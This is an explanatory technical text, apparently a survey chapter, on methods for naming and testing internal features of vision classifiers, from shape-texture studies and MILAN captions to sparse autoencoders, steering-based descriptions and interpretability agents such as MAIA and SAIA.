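Unlike the experiments above, *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) compared texture with shape, and did so without a list of names. The researchers repainted photographs with different textures and made two kinds of pairs: the same photograph in two textures, and two different photographs in the same texture. If a neuron's activations correlate across the first kind of pair, it encodes something about shape, and if they correlate across the second, it encodes something about texture. From these correlations, the researchers estimated what share of each stage of ResNet-50 encodes shape and what share encodes texture.

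In a second test, they froze the network and trained a small extra network, called a read-out, to mark the object's pixels using only the activations of one stage. They measured how much the marked pixels overlapped with the true region, averaged over the categories. They also trained another read-out to label each pixel with its class.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
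| Share encoding shape | 12.5% | 14.1% | 14.6% | 15.3% | 17.0% |
| Share encoding texture | 42.2% | 40.2% | 39.5% | 37.9% | 33.8% |
| Overlap, object's region only | 44.7% | 52.7% | 59.6% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Overlap, region and class | 4.6% | 6.4% | 10.9% | 33.9% | 50.9% |

Texture has a larger share than shape at every stage, but shape's share grows with depth. Training on repainted photographs, which also raises ResNet-50's shape bias, increased the last stage's shape share to 26.2% and lowered its texture share to 23.3%, but barely changed the first three stages.

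Islam and colleagues conclude that even early stages encode a surprising amount of shape. The evidence for the first stage is weak, since the same kind of read-out reached 48.0% on the last stage of an untrained ResNet-50. The later stages of trained networks score well above that. "Shape" also has two meanings here. The read-out needs the object's whole region, whereas the image pairs share everything that repainting leaves unchanged, including short pieces of contour.

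The researchers then set 300 of the last stage's 2,048 neurons to zero and used the read-outs again. For the network trained on ordinary photographs, the overlap for region and class fell from 50.9% to 38.0% without the neurons most specific to shape, and to 37.6% without those most specific to texture. It also fell to 40.0% without 300 neurons that were specific to neither, so most of the drop came from losing any 300 neurons. For the network trained on repainted photographs, the overlap fell from 53.7% to 25.8% without the shape neurons, 27.9% without the texture neurons and 30.1% without the neurons specific to neither. Islam and colleagues take this as support for the view that this network relies more on its shape neurons, but the two-point gap between the shape and texture results is slight evidence. They also measured the effect only on the read-outs, so the experiment doesn't show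 which neurons the classifier needs for its own labels.

### What a fixed list cannot name

Islam and colleagues note that Network Dissection can't estimate how many neurons encode shape, because Broden has no shape concepts. A neuron that responds to round outlines might get the name of some round object, or no name. The 2020 version of the method lists 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, but no shapes or textures. Mu and Andreas warn that a missing label doesn't prove that a network lacks the concept.

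Users of the open-vocabulary method can add words such as "round" to the list if the segmentation model can find round things. The arrangement of an object's parts is harder to add. In a scrambled picture of a bear, the pixels of the head and paws would keep the labels "head" and "paw", so overlap with those labels can't show whether a neuron's response depends on the parts being in the right places.

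TCAV uses examples of a concept, so the concept doesn't need a name. A user could collect intact silhouettes as the concept and scrambled ones as the contrast, then test whether the difference affects the network's prediction of a class. But the user has to suspect the right concept first. Nobody would have collected pictures of metal tokens to test a pneumonia detector without already suspecting that the tokens mattered. A language model can write descriptions without a fixed list, though someone still has to check them.

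## How can a language model put an internal feature into words?

A captioning model can describe what the images that activate an internal feature have in common, without a list of names written in advance. But it can describe the wrong thing, such as a bird when the feature responds to the branch it sits on. A method from 2026 avoids this by adding the feature to a blank image inside the network and asking a vision-language model to describe the result. These descriptions were less accurate overall than those based on images, but combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

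### Captioning the regions that activate a neuron

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a short phrase describing each neuron. One example in the paper is a neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. No single word on a list would describe that behavior.

MILAN starts from the 15 images that activate a neuron most, and marks the regions where the activation is in the neuron's top 1%. To learn how people describe such regions, the researchers asked paid workers what each neuron's regions had in common. Three workers described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, which included classifiers, image generators and a vision transformer.

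The researchers trained two models on these 60,000 descriptions. One estimates the probability that a person would give a description *d* after seeing the neuron's regions *E*. The other uses only the text, and estimates the probability that a person would give that description for any neuron at all. MILAN generates 50 likely captions and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

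As in CLIP-Dissect, the second term penalises descriptions that would fit almost anything, so a specific caption such as "splashes of water" can score higher than "animals". MILAN sets λ to only 0.2, because a much larger value would also penalise common words such as "the" and produce clumsy phrases.

Hernandez and colleagues compared the captions with human descriptions of networks that MILAN hadn't trained on. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.35, the same captioner without the second term scored 0.27, and Network Dissection scored 0.25. For a ResNet trained on scenes, the second term made almost no difference (0.31 against 0.30). The comparison favours MILAN somewhat, because it learned from the kind of phrases that the test uses, whereas Network Dissection gives one-word answers.

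MILAN made some odd mistakes. It described a neuron that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes". For a neuron that people described as "the crowd", it wrote "athletes", who were in the picture but outside the marked regions. *DeViL* (2023) trained two newer captioning models on the same human descriptions, and their average score was only slightly higher, 0.38 against 0.36. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN is limited on other kinds of image because it needs a collection of human descriptions.

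### Auditing and editing a network

Once every neuron has a caption, a user can search the captions for a word. Hernandez and colleagues used this to check networks trained on a version of ImageNet in which all human faces are blurred to protect privacy. They searched for words such as "face" or "eyes", then inspected the matching neurons. They found 213 neurons selective for human faces in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet and 142 in the same architectures trained on blurred images. Blurring reduced the number by a third, but the networks still learned to respond to faces. A few of the neurons seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces.

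They also tried to remove a spurious feature. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the training images. In the test images, the printed name was random and usually wrong. The network got 58.8% of these right, compared with 69.9% without misleading text.

MILAN's captions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. The researchers switched these neurons off one by one, starting with those whose removal hurt accuracy least on images without misleading text. Switching off 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, closing a little under half the gap. Applying the same ordering to all neurons raised accuracy by less than one point, so the captions helped find the right neurons. However, the researchers used the misleading images to decide when to stop. Without them, the gain was 3.1 points,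 which is the fairer figure for someone who doesn't know in advance what the misleading images will look like.

In a third experiment, on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, switching off the neurons whose captions had the most adjectives lowered accuracy faster than switching off random neurons. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that neurons that respond to attributes matter a lot to the network. But these neurons are most common in the early layers, and damage there affects every later layer, so their position may explain part of the effect.

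### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to unrelated things, so a caption can't describe them with a single subject. Hernandez and colleagues found one that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, and MILAN's caption missed the cupcakes. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cites a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *PURE* (2024) describes one that responds to dogs and mazes. Such neurons make it harder to tell what a classifier relies on, because switching one off removes two unrelated things at once.

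The usual explanation was superposition. On this view, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept its own direction in a layer's activations, and different directions share neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts. Stripes have the direction (1, 0), fur has (0, 1), and wheels have (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then responds to both stripes and wheels, so neither word alone would be a good name for it. If an image patch produces the activations (2.1, 2.1), it could contain stripes and fur together, or just a wheel.

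A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions by explaining each set of activations with as few of them as possible. In the version used by Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, an encoder and a decoder compute

$$f = \text{TopK}(zW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{z} = fW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *z* is the layer's activations at one position in the image. The encoder computes one number per direction, and TopK keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder adds up the remaining directions to produce *ẑ*. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to bring *ẑ* as close as possible to *z*. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one internal feature.

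Suppose *k* is 1, the *b* terms are zero, and the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder. For the activations (2.1, 2.1), the encoder computes 2.1 for stripes, 2.1 for fur and 2.94 for wheels. It keeps only the wheels value, and the decoder returns 2.94 × (0.7, 0.7), or about (2.06, 2.06), very close to the original.

Ferrando and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, allowing 25 features to be active at each position. One autoencoder, for a middle layer of an image encoder, found features for animals, vehicles, clothing and trees, as well as surface textures and repeating patterns. In an earlier study, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. Researchers had already found neurons there that detect curves at various angles, and the autoencoders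 found curve detectors for some of the missing angles. Some neurons that had seemed meaningless contributed to features that people could interpret.

Researchers can also split a mixed neuron without an autoencoder. *PURE* traces which earlier parts of the network activated the neuron for each image. In the example of dogs and mazes, different earlier parts activated the neuron for dogs than for mazes, so the method could split it into a dog feature and a maze feature.

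### Are neurons clean after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons for the wrong reason. Cammarata had helped find one of the best-known examples of superposition, a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because nothing later in the network recovers the car from those neurons.

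The strongest evidence about vision models comes from a redesigned InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Changing the architecture to help deep layers learn, while keeping the same model size and training data, raised the share to 99–100%. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

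Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a language model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can still be active for unrelated reasons at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

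In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 language models with the same limit on error. For each word or word fragment, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

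This leaves the question open for the image classifiers in the texture debate. Cammarata's figure of 99–100% applies to a modified network. Retraining the original InceptionV1 design still produces messy deep layers, although Cammarata found that even there the messiest neurons had mostly expanded into related subjects. Nobody in this exchange tested ResNet-50 or CLIP.

Even if neurons are free of superposition, autoencoders may still be useful on the residual stream, the running set of numbers to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in this stream but not in the neurons, because the stream has to hold much more in limited space. Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, so the features they found could be worth naming whichever side is right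 about neurons.

### Showing top images or steering a blank one

Naming an autoencoder's thousands of features requires an efficient method. *AnyBottle* selects a smaller set of features before naming any. It repeatedly adds the feature that best explains where a simple classifier still disagrees with a more complex one. Ferrando and colleagues instead name every feature automatically, using vision-language models that can write sentences about images.

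They studied the image encoders of two such models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. In each case, the full model also wrote the descriptions. They compared three methods:

- **Top images.** A program finds the five images with the highest average activation for the feature. It either masks the parts where the feature is inactive or overlays a green heat map on the parts where it is active. The model then describes in one sentence what the highlighted parts have in common.
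- **Steering.** The model receives a plain white image. While the encoder processes it, a program adds the feature's direction to the activations at every position in one layer. The model then describes the "highlighted element" in the image.
- **Both together.** The model receives the top images, and the program adds the feature's direction while the encoder processes them.

For a feature with direction $w_i$, steering replaces the activations *z* with

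$$z' = z + \alpha w_i$$

where α sets the strength. The researchers chose α using 500 of the features. If the direction stands for berries on thin branches, the later layers should receive roughly what they would receive from a picture of such branches, and the language model should describe branches. Black images and random noise worked about as well as white ones. Steering needs no collection of images, whereas finding the top images requires running a large collection through the encoder first.

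Ferrando and colleagues tested the descriptions by generating images from them. They scored the descriptions by AUROC, the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Encoder and layer | Steering | Top images, masked | Both, masked | Top images, heat maps | Both, heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.788 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
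| Gemma 3, later | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.810 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.823 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

Steering alone had the lowest score in every row, but adding it to the top images always helped. Steering alone did relatively better on a second test. A segmentation model marked the region that matched the description, and the researchers measured its overlap with the region where the feature was active. In Gemma's middle layer, steering and masked top images had the same average overlap, 0.211. In the later layer, steering was slightly ahead, at 0.204 against 0.194.

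The steered descriptions depend on the feature. On a sample of 1,000 features, steering with the real feature directions gave an AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.439 for random directions of the same length. But the language model can invent things. When the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, received the white image without steering, it described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller versions correctly described a blank white space. Even so, the largest model gave the best descriptions under steering, and the smallest gave the worst.

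Comparing the descriptions from steering and from top images also gives a rough check on them. When the two descriptions of a feature were similar, the one from top images tended to score higher. Both methods use the same language model, so they could still share a mistake, though probably not one caused by the choice of images.

### Naming the bird instead of the branch

A model can describe a feature wrongly by naming something that often appears with it, usually in the foreground, instead of the feature itself. Ferrando and colleagues call this mistake *contextual bias*. For example, photographs of branches with berries often include birds, and the model described the top images for one branch feature as a "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". With steering, it described a dense cluster of thin branches with small dark berries. With the top images and steering together, it wrote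 "flowering tree branch".

To measure it, they took the 300 features with the largest difference in overlap between steering and top images. They then had Gemma 3 sort each description into background, animal or other, and counted the features that steering described as background and another method described as an animal.

| Encoder | Top images, masked | Both, masked | Top images, heat maps | Both, heat maps |
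|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 23 | 12 | 125 | 116 |
| InternVL3 | 19 | 13 | 125 | 117 |

The paper gives the 125 cases for Gemma as 47.7%, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%, the percentage it gives for the same count in InternVL3. One of the two Gemma figures must be wrong. Either way, the rate doesn't apply to features in general, because the researchers chose these 300 for how much the methods disagreed. Steering's count of zero was almost guaranteed, because the count starts from features that steering had described as background.

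From the table, masking seems to be a simpler remedy than steering. In Gemma, masking reduced the number of cases from 125 to 23, while adding steering to the heat maps reduced it only to 116. A mask hides most of the bird, whereas a heat map leaves it in full view and the model tends to describe it.

Yet the heat maps had the higher AUROC in every row of the earlier table, possibly because the test can't detect this mistake. An image generator asked for a bird on a branch will draw a branch too, and the branch will activate the feature. The description then scores well even though it names the wrong thing. The masked images are therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants to know whether a feature responds to an animal's fur or to the grass around it.

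Steering tends to produce names for simpler properties, such as patterns and surfaces, so it could help find texture features that descriptions of top images might miss by naming the object instead. It may be less suited to shape. Adding the same direction at every position gives the model no outline or arrangement of parts, so a feature for the layout of a dog's body might look like dog-coloured texture. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this.

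A description can leave open what a feature responds to. Ferrando and colleagues found possible features for depth and perspective in Gemma's encoder, although earlier work had suggested that such features were unique to DINOv2. Under steering, the language model described one feature as a blurred background "creating a sense of depth", and they found another for converging lines. The researchers call these findings anecdotal. The "depth" feature might respond only to blur, which often appears behind an object in a photograph but is a much simpler property than distance.

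### Explaining a single prediction

A name for an internal feature describes what the feature responds to across many images. It doesn't show whether the network used the feature to classify a particular image. Other methods start from a single prediction and look for words that describe the evidence behind it. That evidence may involve hundreds of neurons.

*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds words to a heat map. The usual heat map is a sum of the activation maps in the last convolutional layer, each weighted by how much its filter matters for the predicted class. For each filter, TextCAM takes the images that activate it most and least, and finds the direction in CLIP's activations that best separates them. It adds up these directions with the same weights as the heat map, taking into account how active each filter is in the image. Then it picks from a list the few words whose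 CLIP representations best match the total.

They tested TextCAM on computer-drawn pictures of red or blue cubes and balls. One classifier had learned to tell the shapes apart and another the colours, both using the same underlying network. For a picture of a blue cube, the two heat maps were nearly identical, because both highlighted the object. TextCAM gave "cube" for the shape classifier and "blue" for the colour classifier. A heat map, such as one over a zebra's flank, can't make this distinction. The test was easy, though, because there were only six words to choose from and the two properties are simple to separate.

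TEXTER, a 2026 method, creates an artificial picture meant to contain the features that mattered for a vision model's decision, then uses CLIP to find phrases that match the picture. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) write in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* that the picture can still contain things that didn't affect the decision. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, TEXTER and an older method produced phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", which fit many birds.

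Their own method, FaithTrace, measures how much a phrase matters to the class score. It does the same calculation as TCAV does for a single image, but uses CLIP to get the direction from a phrase instead of from a set of example pictures. For the brambling, FaithTrace chose "orange mottled plumage". On a ResNet-50, moving the activations towards TEXTER's best phrase would have lowered the class score in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for FaithTrace's. But FaithTrace uses this measure to choose its phrases, so it was bound to do well.

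Both methods choose from phrases that language models write in advance. One model gets only the class name and lists what such an object usually looks like, while another also gets the image. If a classifier recognised bramblings by a photographer's watermark, the method could report this only if the model that received the image had mentioned the watermark. Otherwise, the method would choose the most influential phrase on the list, which might well be about plumage.

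## Can an AI agent find what a classifier relies on by running experiments?

An AI agent can find some of the features that a classifier relies on by making test images and comparing the classifier's scores. Researchers tested the agent SAIA on artificial detectors that they had built to rely on particular features, and it described those features somewhat better than earlier methods did. In real models, SAIA found that CLIP gives higher scores to teachers when they are in classrooms, and that the object detector YOLOv8 gives higher scores to pedestrians when they are at crosswalks. But when an agent makes its own test images, it often changes more than the feature it is testing.

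An AI agent can test its description of a neuron by generating new images and measuring the neuron's response. For example, if the images that activate a neuron most show birds on branches, the agent can generate a picture of a bare branch to check whether the neuron detects branches or birds. A model that only describes the top images can't run this test, so it could mistake a branch detector for a bird detector.

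### MAIA, the forerunner

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which uses GPT-4V to study other vision models. GPT-4V receives a question, such as what a certain neuron responds to, and writes short Python programs to investigate it. The programs can fetch the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most, generate or edit images, and measure the neuron's response. To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can have a second copy of GPT-4V describe an image without access to the earlier experiments.

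The researchers tested MAIA on 85 artificial neurons, each designed to respond to a known feature, such as stripes. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to those written by human experts using the same tools in 53%.

On real neurons, MAIA improved on MILAN mainly in the later layers. In the last stage of ResNet-152, generated images that matched MAIA's descriptions produced an average activation of 7.10, compared with 5.41 for MILAN's. In the first stage, the figures were 0.78 for MAIA and 0.82 for MILAN. The experiments therefore helped little in the early layers, where neurons for colours and simple patterns are common.

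MAIA also helped remove a spurious feature. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own type of background. The test pictures paired breeds and backgrounds differently. MAIA examined the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on those neurons.

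| Neurons used | Pictures used to choose them | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 (original network) | – | 73.1% |
| 22, chosen statistically | usual pairings | 75.7% |
| 22, chosen by MAIA | usual pairings | 83.7% |
| 22, chosen statistically | balanced pairings | 86.5% |

MAIA's choice scored eight points higher than a statistical choice from the same pictures. Someone who could collect 320 balanced pictures would have done better without an agent. The task also suited MAIA, because the dog pictures came from an earlier version of the image generator that MAIA used for its experiments.

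### How SAIA checks its own conclusions

MAIA stops when it is confident of its answer. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a test that the answer has to pass first. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. It studies a classifier's score for one class, and looks for features that raise or lower the score while the object is still in the picture. It can:

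- get the classifier's score for any image;
- fetch the highest-scoring images from a collection;
- generate images from text;
- edit an image, for example to change the colour of a suit;
- get a written summary of what several images have in common.

SAIA lists possible explanations, writes code to test them, looks at the images and scores, and revises the list. When it studied a teddy-bear detector, it first concluded that the detector favoured teddy bears in educational settings.

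To check this, a separate language model wrote ten prompts for teddy bears in educational settings, which should score high, and ten for teddy bears elsewhere, which should score low. An image generator drew the pictures and the detector scored them. The two groups' average scores were too close together for SAIA to stop. The highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, not to educational settings in general, so SAIA took "child interaction" as its new hypothesis and began another round of experiments.

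The first answer was a reasonable mistake, since classrooms and nurseries are full of children. One of the teddy-bear detectors that Li and colleagues built favours pictures with a young person. If this example used that detector, the second answer was nearly right.

SAIA usually finishes in two to four rounds and stops after ten at most. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

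### Detectors with a planted reliance

Nobody knows the full list of features that a trained classifier relies on, so it is hard to mark an agent's answer right or wrong. Li and colleagues therefore built 130 detectors with a known reliance. Each combines two existing models. One finds the object, such as a bird, and the other checks for an attribute, such as a beach in the background. If the object is present and its detection score is *d*, the combined detector returns

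$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} d & \text{if the attribute is present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,d & \text{if the attribute is missing} \end{cases}$$

If there is no bird, it returns a low random score. Suppose *d* is 0.8. With α = 0.9, a bird on a beach scores 0.8 and a bird in a forest scores 0.08. With α = 0.5, the bird in the forest scores 0.4, so the reliance is harder to notice. (The paper calls α the factor that multiplies the score, but its statement that a larger α means a stronger reliance makes sense only if α is the share that the score loses.)

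The 18 kinds of reliance consist of five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as a vase with flowers in it), and four based on the gender or age of a person in the picture. Thirty of the detectors reverse a stereotype. For example, one apron detector favours aprons worn by men.

Li and colleagues scored each description by its predictiveness. As in SAIA's self-check, a language model uses the description to write prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. A threshold then divides the detector's actual scores into high and low:

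$$\text{predictiveness} = \frac{\text{images whose actual score is on the predicted side}}{\text{all images}}$$

If eight of the first ten images score high and nine of the other ten score low, the predictiveness is 17/20 = 0.85.

SAIA's average predictiveness rose over the rounds and approached that of the true descriptions. Its final score was higher than those of a MILAN-style description from top images and a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. It also exceeded the best of ten MAIA-style runs, so extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. But SAIA revises its answer until the answer passes a test almost identical to the one used for its final score, which gives it an advantage over methods without such a test.

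A second comparison avoids this problem. GPT-4 compared two candidate descriptions with the true one and chose the closer in meaning. It chose SAIA's description over a rival's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the rival, where 50% would mean no difference. The lead is modest, but GPT-4 had to choose even when both candidates were equally good. If SAIA were clearly better on a fifth of the detectors and equally good on the rest, it would win 60% of the time.

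Li and colleagues also built ten detectors with two planted attributes each. Five gave a full score only if both attributes were present, as in a picture of a wooden bench on a beach. The other five accepted either attribute, as in a picture of any wooden bench or any bench on a beach.

| Detector requires | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
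| Both attributes | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either attribute | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The self-check works well for detectors that require both attributes, such as a detector for benches that are wooden and on a beach. If SAIA's hypothesis is "wooden benches", some of the images it expects to score high will show wooden benches in parks. Their low scores show that the hypothesis is incomplete. If either attribute is enough, all the wooden benches score high and the metal benches score low unless one happens to be on a beach, so the incomplete hypothesis can pass the check.

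SAIA found neither attribute in three of the five detectors, so its poor results can't be mainly due to stopping after it finds one attribute, which is the explanation Li and colleagues suggest. For the bench detector, it answered "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so SAIA had found something that often occurs with the planted attribute rather than the attribute itself.

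### Classrooms, laboratories and crosswalks

Li and colleagues then used SAIA on CLIP and on a version of YOLOv8 trained for driving scenes. They used CLIP to score how well each image matched a caption such as "A picture of a scientist", and for YOLOv8 they used its detection score for the object. They compared the average scores of images with and without the feature SAIA had named, first on generated images and then on real ones.

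| Model and class | Feature named by SAIA | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | view from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

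All the differences go in the direction SAIA predicted, but some are more convincing than others. The laboratory result holds up fairly well on real photographs, while the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 for classrooms and from 0.06 to 0.01 for a third CLIP class, wine glasses. CLIP's similarity scores vary within a narrow range, so even a small difference can change an answer. However, the averages come without any measure of spread, so it is hard to rule out chance for the smallest gaps.

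CLIP's use of classrooms may also be sensible. A generated picture of a teacher in a supermarket might contain nothing that identifies the person as a teacher, in which case a lower score would be correct.

The crosswalk result matters more, especially for a driving system, because a pedestrian is recognisable anywhere. It also has the largest gap on real photographs, 0.42. But people at crosswalks may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars than people elsewhere, and either could raise the score. A better test would replace the crosswalk with plain road in the same photograph without changing the pedestrian.

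### What can go wrong with the agent's experiments

The planted reliances are simpler than those a network is likely to learn. Each is a single attribute with a short name, and another model can already recognise it. SAIA's instructions also contain hints about the answers. They include settings and demographics as things to consider, and give "white dogs" and surfboards "in a beach setting" as examples, while the benchmark includes white objects and beach settings. None of the 18 kinds involves an object's shape, and only wood and ceramic are close to textures. The benchmark therefore can't show whether SAIA would recognise that a classifier relies on elephant skin instead of a cat's outline.

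Separating those two cues would require unusual pictures, which image tools are worst at making. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA's editing tool had trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. The tool also did better when told to replace something than when told to remove it. A better image generator improved MAIA's descriptions in two of the three networks they tested.

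Li and colleagues tested how SAIA handles bad images by blanking the prompt in half of its image requests. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these trials. It sometimes switched tools, for example by editing a real photograph instead of generating a new one. But subtler flaws, such as a child appearing in every picture of an "educational setting", are much harder to detect than a picture unrelated to its prompt.

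Stereotypes can enter through both the language model that proposes explanations and the image generator. When SAIA asked for "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always drew a man. To test the effect, Li and colleagues used a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man and changed "a person" in SAIA's prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in different proportions. SAIA found the reliance every time, but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men, presumably because it had fewer pictures of women for comparison. Its predictiveness was also lower for the detectors that reversed a stereotype, though it improved over the rounds.

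An agent can also stop experimenting too early. MAIA once generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than the real images had. It based its final description on that one picture without trying others.

### Simpler loops and stronger models

Later systems still run repeated experiments, some with fewer tools. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) names neurons using only a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and an image generator. The language model receives a list of concepts with their average activations and proposes a new concept. The generator draws five pictures of it, and the program adds the concept and its average activation to the list. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that covers the best three. For one neuron, the list began with "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting".

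On a test with generated images, LINE's names had an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect's. The test used the same image generator as LINE. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its score fell but was still higher than the other methods' scores. Changing the generator made no difference on a test without generated images. A loop of this kind can therefore fit its descriptions partly to the peculiarities of one generator, and SAIA's self-check carries the same risk.

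They also tried removing the named object from real pictures. Removing the volcano or the steam train reduced the matching neuron's activation almost to zero. In other cases, the editing tool left the object in place or added artefacts, so a failed test didn't necessarily mean the name was wrong.

Other groups have adapted the approach to different tasks. *AnyBottle* includes a compact version of MAIA for small local models and tells it to conclude after 25 rounds. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains an agent to ask questions that a vision-language model gets wrong. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) repeatedly forms and tests hypotheses about features in language models, and reports better descriptions than from a single pass.

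A stronger model doesn't guarantee that the experiments will help. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain parts of language models that researchers had already studied. The agent made about 14 tool calls per part, yet matched the published explanations about as well as the same model did in one pass over a fixed set of results. Claude could recite one of the published explanations from memory and guess something close to others. When Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results for the explanation it could recite, its accuracy fell only once the scrambling was severe.

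A language model could guess that a classifier for teachers relies on classrooms without running any experiments. Li and colleagues didn't compare SAIA with a model that guesses from the class name alone. Their reversed detectors partly make up for this, because the obvious guess is wrong for them and SAIA's answers still improved with more rounds.

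## How can one tell whether a name is right?

The usual way to test a name for an internal feature is to check whether it fits the images that activate the feature most. This test misses names that are too broad, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds only to brown dogs. Testing the neuron on images generated from the name can expose that mistake, but it can't detect a name that is too narrow. When researchers compared names with neurons' activity on all kinds of images, even the best naming method had an average correlation of only about 0.2.

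### A neuron that responds to brown dogs

Suppose a collection of 10,000 images includes 500 dogs, and 100 of the dogs are brown. A neuron is active for the 100 brown dogs and for nothing else. Two numbers show how well a name fits it:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{images that activate the neuron and match the name}}{\text{images that activate the neuron}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{images that activate the neuron and match the name}}{\text{images that match the name}}$$

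"Dog" matches all 100 images that activate the neuron, so its recall is 100%. But the neuron is active for only 100 of the 500 dogs, so its precision is 20%. "Brown dog" scores 100% on both. Someone who looks only at the top-activating images will see nothing but brown dogs, and both names fit every one of them. (Some papers swap the two terms, because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept instead of using the name to predict the neuron's activity.)

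Now add a third name, "brown spaniel", which matches 30 of the brown dogs.

| Name | Images it matches | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUROC against random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 500 | 100% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Brown dog | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Brown spaniel | 30 | 30% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.995 |

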